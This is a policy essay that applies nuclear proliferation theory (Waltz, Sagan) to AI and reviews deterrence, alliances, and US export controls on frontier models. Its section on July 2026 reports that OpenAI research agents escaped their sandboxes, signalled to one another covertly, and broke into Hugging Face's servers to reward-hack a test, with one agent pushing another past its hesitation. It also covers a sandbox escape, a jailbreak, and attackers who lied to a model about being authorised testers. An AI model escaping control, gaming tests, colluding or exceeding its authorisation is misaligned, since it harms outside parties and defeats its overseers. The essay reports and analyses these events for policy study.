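Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than how fast it is really advancing. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain an unstoppable weapon might attack the rival's data centres. Mueller adds that an attack is hard to deter if the attacker has little to lose, since even a tiny chance of success then makes it worth trying. In Waltz's account of nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a tiny chance of enormous loss is enough to prevent an attack. Breaking into a rival's laboratory to steal a model or disable some computers usually risks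 little, so uncertainty can tempt leaders to try it instead of making them cautious.

Fearon sees one way uncertainty about AI might help keep the peace. If each army suspects that the other has penetrated its computers, neither can be confident that a complicated invasion will work. He calls the effect mild, and it depends on the two sides having roughly equal abilities.

### Allies who can pool what they have

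Waltz argues that allies gain little by combining their nuclear forces. The quality of warheads, missiles and command systems matters more than their number, and no government will let another decide whether to use the weapons when the decision may be suicidal. Lesser states therefore cannot change the balance between the great powers by joining forces.

Allies can combine their AI forces. A government can give an ally a copy of a model and still keep its own. Several countries can use their chips on one project, although training a single model across distant data centres is difficult, and defenders in one country can tell the others about the software flaws they find. Because countries can help each other in these ways without it being suicidal, weaker countries have more to gain from alliances than they would with nuclear weapons, and the number of separate holders is a worse guide to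 their strength.

One worry about alliances from the nuclear case also applies to AI. Britain and France wanted their own weapons partly because they doubted that Washington would risk American cities to defend Europe. A country that relies on American AI has a similar but milder doubt about whether it will keep its access. Anthropic's foreign customers had good reason to feel that doubt in June 2026, when a US order led the company to switch off two models. Keeping an open-weight model on domestic machines is a cheap precaution against losing access, and it alarms neighbouring countries far less than a bomb would.

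### Holders whom nobody can find or punish

Waltz expected even harsh or unstable governments to be careful with the bomb because others could identify and punish them. He argued that a state that set off a weapon anonymously could never be sure of staying hidden. He even thought a nuclear-armed Libya would have to moderate its rhetoric, because the victim of somebody else's anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike it.

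A cyberattack gives its victim less evidence of who attacked. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and no person had told them to attack. Threats of retaliation cannot deter an attack that nobody decided to make, though the prospect of lawsuits or regulation might persuade a company to take more care.

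Mueller makes the same distinction for attacks on AI laboratories. A state could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hack or sabotage them without leaving proof. He adds that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage, which limits the problem without removing it. Waltz claimed only that nuclear weapons protect a state's survival and undisputed territory, and he recognised that most of what states do to each other falls far short of threatening either.

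Waltz's argument also assumes that the most chaotic governments will never start building a bomb, because doing so takes years of work by a stable team of scientists and administrators. A disorganised group can download a frontier model, even though it still could not train one. Waltz valued the slow spread of nuclear weapons because it gave holders time to learn, but new models reach so many people within months that their holders get little of that time.

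Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups. He writes that if AI let people everywhere design, build and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Such a person has no cities that others could threaten to destroy in retaliation, and may not expect to survive anyway. Fearon is slightly less worried about governments using biological or chemical weapons, partly because governments can deter one another. Deterrence may therefore keep working between states but have little effect on many of the people who gain access to AI.

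Companies are easier to punish than nuclear states, since they have offices, bank accounts and managers who fear prison. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND, think private firms may matter as much as states in determining how AI is used. But Kreps notes that firms' timetables and incentives can differ from those of their governments, so a corporate misstep could start an escalation that no government intended.

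An optimist can still argue that more holders of AI would make the world safer, but would have to show that widely available AI strengthens defence by making hospitals, banks and power grids harder to attack. Waltz's case for deterrence gives this argument little support, because it concerns states that remain open to attack and are safe only because they can retaliate.

### Organisations with narrow goals

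Sagan's account of organisations does not depend on assumptions about missiles or cities. He describes organisations that look for problems only where experience has taught them to look, mistake a convenient measure of success for the goal itself, and learn mainly from failure. Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which Sagan borrows, covers nuclear power plants, chemical works and oil tankers, and AI laboratories could reasonably be added to that list.

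In one of Sagan's more comic examples, the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages to a missile-submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. It considered the cable safe from spies, and it put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near it. An American submarine crew easily found the cable and tapped it to get the fleet's patrol orders. The Soviet general staff assumed the system was secure and kept using it until a spy told Moscow it was not.

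People may also conceal failures from their superiors. Senior managers would rather blame an operator than an expensive procedure, so operators have good reason not to report mistakes. Sagan recounts that officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and that during the investigation somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

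Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the RAND collection that competition was already making AI companies cut corners in 2025. Developers typically reported outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage acknowledges that shorter tests may partly reflect better procedures. But if that were the whole explanation, he would expect companies to fix more known faults before release, yet OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

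Some of Sagan's argument applies only to armed forces. Company managers do not share military officers' professional leaning towards preventive war, and civilian control, his main remedy, helps little when civilians are already in charge. But a company under pressure to beat a competitor to market can neglect safety just as much as a bomber command trying to protect its budget.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

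OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face resembles Sagan's case studies in several ways. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company spent May and June training several research models it did not plan to release. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and going online without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. It closed the weaknesses it found and later rebuilt the service, and tests of the models' hacking ability then resumed. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

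By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Some that were stuck on their tasks began to look for the answers on other companies' computers. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the break-in the next day. It says its customers' data was not affected. The harm was therefore modest, but the agents had been inside another company's systems for more than a week before OpenAI realised.

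The agents were reward hacking, the developers' term for completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but some had read that the test also checked how they had reached it, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the extra attacks did not raise the score.

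Sagan describes a person who, like the agents, pursued a measure of success in a way that defeated its purpose. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards because it was testing which ones they needed. The test was a precaution, but it created the danger, as did the armed bombers that the Strategic Air Command sent to watch over the radar station at Thule. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI was therefore watching an especially capable research model less closely than the models it sold. Sagan worries similarly about secret nuclear programmes,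 because few outsiders can check whether the work is safe.

The incident also bears on Sagan's concern about leaders who delegate the authority to use their weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told certain officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear attack had hit Baghdad. That January, the American bombing of an ammunition store caused an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it was nuclear. Delegation is routine with AI agents, which developers build to act without asking at every step. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents paused because attacking an outside company seemed unauthorised, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Brundage fears a military version of this, a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene.

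Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, delayed some of its training and tightened its security. It also planned to handle incidents centrally, which addresses the failure to pass on what one team had seen in May. This supports Sagan's claim that organisations learn after failures, but OpenAI learned faster than the American military, which repeated many of its risky practices from the Cuban crisis in a nuclear alert eleven years later. Publicity probably helped. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet. Competitors might learn nothing from a similar accident that stayed inside one company's network.

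### Do more holders mean more accidents?

A simple calculation shows why pessimists worry about numbers. Suppose that each of n holders has a probability p of a serious accident in any year, and that one holder's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, each holder's yearly chance of an accident, is 1 per cent (a figure chosen only for illustration), nine holders have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one accident in a year, and fifty have about a 39 per cent chance. At that risk, nine holders would have about one chance in six of going twenty years without an accident. If nuclear states have avoided one for that long, either their true risk is lower, as Waltz would tend to think, or they have been lucky, as Sagan would.

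The formula gives every holder the same risk, which is plainly wrong for AI. The agents behind OpenAI's accident ran mainly on a very capable unreleased model and used an exceptional amount of computing power to reason about their tasks. Somebody running an older model on a few rented chips could hardly have caused it. Ten thousand holders who each have a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident together have about the same risk as one laboratory with a 1 per cent yearly risk. The number of organisations at the frontier and the care they take therefore matter more for accidents of this kind than the number of people who have a model. The total number of people with access matters more for deliberate misuse, because a few of them will want to do harm.

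A serious accident would be hard to define and count, but small ones are clearly not rare. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before it admitted its role in the breach. In that incident, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code.

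The assumption that accidents are independent fits AI even less well. Nuclear states have different weapon designs, crews and rules, whereas fifty holders of the same open-weight model have the same file with the same faults. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers a trick that makes every copy fail. The yearly chance of any accident is then 1 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for fifty independent holders with a 1 per cent risk each, but the accident happens in fifty places at once. Both cases average one failure every two years, but a country could probably cope more easily with one failed hospital system every other year than with fifty on the same day once a century.

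Copies of a model can also make each other more dangerous. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals, which gave them abilities well beyond those of any single agent. Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public collection. Sagan warns that adding backups to a complex system can create hidden faults that disable several parts at once. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another runs this risk, since both may overlook the same thing.

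More holders of AI can also make accidents less harmful, whereas no country can use its own bomb to contain another's nuclear accident. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American laboratory, but Fortune reports that the model's restrictions on hacking got in the way, so the company used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement published by Axios that safety required "broad access to AI for every defender". However, his company's business depends on open models, and attackers can download them too.

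Wide use can also reveal faults that a developer's own testers missed. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can then correct it for every customer, but one that has published the weights can correct only the next version, and users may not switch to it. In the earlier example, fifty holders together would be as safe as nine only if each one's yearly risk fell from 1 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. A product that many people examine and repair could conceivably become more than five times safer, but there is no good evidence yet that wide use improves AI's safety that much.

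| Premise | Source | Does it hold for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer weapons do not make older ones useless | Waltz | Fails | Rival systems compete in security, markets and research; help with pathogens is an exception |
| A small force is enough | Waltz | Fails | More chips and better models keep adding to an advantage, and a model alone does not deter invasion |
| Leaders can easily foresee the damage | Waltz | Fails | Outsiders cannot count capabilities, and developers sometimes misjudge their own models |
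| Allies' forces do not add up | Waltz | Fails | Allies can share models, chips and knowledge of software flaws |
| Spread is slow enough for holders to learn | Waltz | Fails | Open models follow the frontier within months |
| Only capable organisations become holders | Waltz | Transfers in part | True of training a frontier model, but not of downloading one |
| Others can identify and punish the holders | Waltz | Transfers in part | Often true of states and companies, much less so of individuals |
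| Organisations follow routines and pursue narrow goals | Sagan | Transfers | AI companies have budgets, deadlines and test scores to meet |
| Complex, fast-moving systems have accidents | Sagan | Transfers | OpenAI's own safety test led to the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Organisations learn mainly after failures | Sagan | Transfers | OpenAI overlooked a warning in May and made large changes after July |
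| Those in charge of the weapons lean towards preventive war | Sagan | Transfers in part | It may apply to armies that use AI, but not to companies |
| More holders mean more accidents | Sagan | Transfers in part | Risks differ between holders, copies fail together, and some holders help defenders |

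## Weapons-style controls on AI models in practice

Anyone who shares Sagan's worries about new holders has a reason to restrict who gets the most capable models. The US government has tried to do this with export laws that it mainly uses for weapons and sensitive equipment. Such restrictions can apply to weights (who may have a copy of the model file), access (who may use a model that stays on its developer's servers) or knowledge (what people may learn or publish, such as a training method or a flaw that a model has found). Nuclear controls mostly cover physical things, such as uranium, plutonium and the equipment to process them, but governments also keep bomb designs secret.

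### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government long classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required an arms-export licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan and turn back into working software.

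Companies that wanted to sell software abroad without a special licence generally had to limit it to short encryption keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days using idle computers. American firms complained that foreign competitors could offer stronger encryption, and online shops needed encryption that thieves could not break. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) recounts that the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls in 1996, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. The government dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000, but the weak versions stayed in use. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including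 American ones, into using them.

Encryption is a good precedent for controlling knowledge but a poorer one for controlling model weights. A competent programmer who had read about a strong cipher could implement it on any computer, without needing a scarce material comparable to uranium. But someone who has read how a developer trained a frontier model still needs many thousands of chips to train another.

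### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy them. Every other country was in a middle tier, each limited to roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the tiers divided Europe, with western countries in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the middle one.

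The rule also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations, or about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. It exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain a model after its developer has published it, as Andrew Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This made it a frontier target in Toner's terms, since the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Because open models were only months behind, the rule would have covered each closed model for only that long.

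The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to treating AI like nuclear technology. It restricted model weights as well as chips, which are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. It also offered middle-tier countries more chips if they adopted American security rules, somewhat as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian technology to countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons. But nearly every country has joined the treaty, while the United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone and its next administration could drop it.

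The Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of the requirements were due to take effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's reason, which was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, nobody found out whether the control on model weights would have worked.

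### Project Glasswing

The next important restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. About 200 institutions in 15 countries had access by June, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Cody reports that the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by then.

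Project Glasswing controls access to an AI model. Anthropic keeps the weights, chooses the users and can revoke any user's access. Participants keep whatever they learn, but an organisation that learns of a flaw in its own software has a strong reason to fix it. Nuclear suppliers do something similar when they sell a country reactor fuel but not a uranium enrichment plant.

A company can start a restricted-access programme without waiting for a law, but it is in effect making foreign policy when it chooses the participants. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that only American organisations could join at first. The restriction also works only while the company is ahead of its competitors. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that in early July the European Union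 was still negotiating for access to Mythos but could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It provided Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

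Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

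The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

#### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, starting immediately. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela,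 but he applied it to foreigners from every country.

The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents. It makes sense for blueprints or source code, which the engineer could study and then reproduce in China.

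It is much less clear that someone receives an export by typing a question into a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or code. The department previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But a skilled person can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export.

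Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what the department could lawfully have controlled. The weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them, so a rule about weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might have helped fix the problem. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but that would not clearly justify cutting off every other answer. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

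#### The stated reason

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Officials and their allies made the government's case instead. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, or jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the White House. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Bracy repeats the remark in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

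Anthropic gave a different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government offered no public evidence to counter it. Four members of the House, two from each party, requested evidence in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to one developer and whether the department had tested other models by the same standard.

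Other explanations circulated, including a claim, mentioned in Michael Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic's own publicity may also have contributed, since the company had called its first Mythos model too dangerous to release widely. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it.

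If the jailbreak was the problem, a restriction based on nationality was an odd response, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign one. The order in effect recalled Fable 5, and AI Frontiers thought it plausible that officials wanted the model withdrawn for everybody and used export law because it was available.

#### Who lost access and how allies reacted

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that when the model became unavailable, British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Security specialists lost a tool for finding flaws. Nearly 80 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to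 reverse the directive, and the letter later had more than 170 signatories.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the shutdown. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Macron said that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he also explored a way to give "trusted partners" access. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney took the shutdown as a warning against relying on a single supplier.

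Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. President Obama reassured the public that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed non-citizens. Kerry thinks an order against "foreign nationals" similarly treats allies as adversaries and gives them a reason to build their own systems. He counts 46 countries already putting public money into such projects.

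The shutdown did less immediate damage than the reaction suggested. AI Frontiers judged that Europeans could do most of the same work with GPT-5.5 or an open model, except for some cyberdefence. European governments had not yet integrated American models deeply into their public services. A similar shutdown could be much more serious after several years of deep integration.

#### What changed

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days at least, the government rather than Anthropic chose who could use the company's most powerful model. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable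 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that caused the shutdown would score low on it.

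The department kept the power to reimpose the controls. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. That threat makes the voluntary process close to a licensing requirement. OpenAI, too, released GPT-5.6 in stages that month because of government concerns.

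### Did the order work?

In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Justin Sherman (2026) argues that export controls on intangible goods, such as software and data, have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Cody makes the same case about the June order, writing that customs officers can stop a heavy machine, but a trained model is a file that somebody can send in seconds. This is true of a file already in circulation, but the weights of Fable 5 had stayed under Anthropic's control, so no smuggler could supply the model to a customer in Paris. The order held until the government chose to end it.

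Cody's argument about substitutes is stronger. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although it too had completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack. Chinese developers released two strong open models at about the same time. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concludes that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", and that here it could at most gain some time. People who lost access to Fable 5, including attackers, could still do most of what they might have done with it.

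Controlling access also depends on telling users apart. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, and sorting them by intention is harder. In November 2025 the company disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model that they were a security firm running authorised tests. A nuclear inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but a developer has to guess a customer's intentions from their words and behaviour.

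Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, views export controls more favourably. He told The Information in October that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and that Anthropic was under them within two hours of refusing to withdraw the model, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He cites the old limits on encryption as a precedent, as the critics do. He is right about the speed. It is hard to think of a control on uranium or chips that took effect for every user in the world in one evening. This one could because every user depended on the same company's servers. The control also brought Anthropic, which had just filed to list its shares, into two weeks of intensive talks.

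The safeguards the government won are weaker evidence. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier blocks a technique that attackers did not need, because other models would do the same work without that technique. The promise of early access to new models is more valuable, though Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. This kind of pressure also works only on companies that are within American reach and do not release their model weights.

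Joseph Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) offers a better argument for acting early. A government can control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or it can control any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because nobody can "un-export" a capability and proof may arrive too late. That is a strong reason to be strict about weights, but a weaker one to be strict about access, which the developer can cut off later if the evidence gets worse.

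A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu compared the order with controls on enriched uranium. It argued that a model concentrates skills otherwise scattered among many engineers, much as enrichment concentrates uranium-235. This explains well why a model might alarm a government, but Lutnick's order was more like a supplier cutting off reactor fuel than a government confiscating a dangerous material or banning its production. Such a cutoff is quick and reversible, but it hurts customers who had planned around the supply. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, which encouraged European governments to build their own enrichment plants. Huxiu's commentary similarly expects the June order to help open models, because no government can switch them off.

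### The cryptography request of December 2026

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team coordinating with it to do any further work. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. On 5 December they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

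The request was an attempt to control knowledge. The new safeguards restrict access, but they can do little about a discovery already made, and no one can withdraw a way of breaking a cipher once it is public. The nuclear parallel is American law, which treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

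Nuclear controls rely on both secrecy and restrictions on materials. A practical method of breaking a cipher might need only computers, so controlling it would depend almost entirely on secrecy, which would have to hold in every country. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In the 1990s, foreign programmers could do the same mathematics as Americans, and foreign AI models may soon be able to repeat what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have found.

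Secrecy also hurts defenders, because banks and software companies won't know to replace a weak cipher unless someone tells them about it. Security researchers usually warn the people who can fix a software flaw and publish the details later. The same approach could work here if somebody used the delay to replace the affected ciphers, which can take years. The NSA's role is awkward because a weakness that endangers American bank records may also let the agency read a foreign government's messages. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause would serve to protect the records or to read the messages.

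## Restricting access or building resilience

Most people who call for "AI nonproliferation" want only to keep a few catastrophic capabilities, above all help with making a pathogen or attacking a power grid, away from terrorists. Their critics usually fear the same attacks but doubt that restrictions can last, and would put more effort into making hospitals, utilities and public health systems harder to disrupt.

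### The programme for keeping AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets out the fullest version of the programme and aims it at people whom threats cannot deter. One of its examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group with an expert virologist's help could use a contagious disease, which would keep spreading after the attack.

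Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that giving everyone the same AI would let defenders keep up. Developing a treatment takes much longer than releasing a pathogen, and many viruses still have no cure. In computing, they say, software like the Chrome browser gets frequent updates, but operators of power grids and water plants may leave a known software flaw unfixed for years, because the equipment cannot stop running or the company that wrote the program has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay "patch lag".

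Their programme covers chips, model weights and safeguards. Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the declared chips were still there. Manufacturers could also build chips that estimate their position from how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A smuggled chip could then shut itself down.

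Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secured well enough to stop both terrorists and employees who might publish a model on principle. They think keeping out the best intelligence services is unrealistic, because it could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They regard publication as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival power, because a published model is available to everyone. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills.

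The safeguards would apply to models that stay on their developers' servers. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a working virologist could get answers that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards before attackers did. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing because good practice changes too quickly for regulators to set it out in rules.

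None of these measures has to be perfect, because each is meant to catch some of what the others miss. But identity checks and filters stop mattering once somebody publishes a comparable model, so the programme depends heavily on the ban on publication. That ban would need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to agree out of self-interest. They point to the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical material left over from the Soviet Union. An engineered disease would threaten China as much as the United States, so their expectation is reasonable for virology, but less so for hacking, which both governments do themselves.

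### Toner's alternative

Toner accepts that AI may soon make massively harmful attacks easier and that some people will attempt them. She objects to permanently denying access, because controls on a given level of capability become more invasive and less effective as that capability gets cheaper. Within a couple of years, an authority might have to monitor people with gaming computers.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the months before a capability becomes widely available, to prepare. For cyberattacks, that could mean training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For disease, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay for vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and stockpile protective equipment. She is not an expert in either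 field and offers these as illustrations.

Toner accepts some restrictions. She welcomes the current delay between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent, and would support limited efforts to lengthen it. She also thinks chip controls could limit how many organisations train frontier models, though they are useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement. Chips that report their location might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

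Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because preparation can start before the capability arrives. Some warning preceded Claude Mythos Preview. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, people reported AI-discovered software flaws in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

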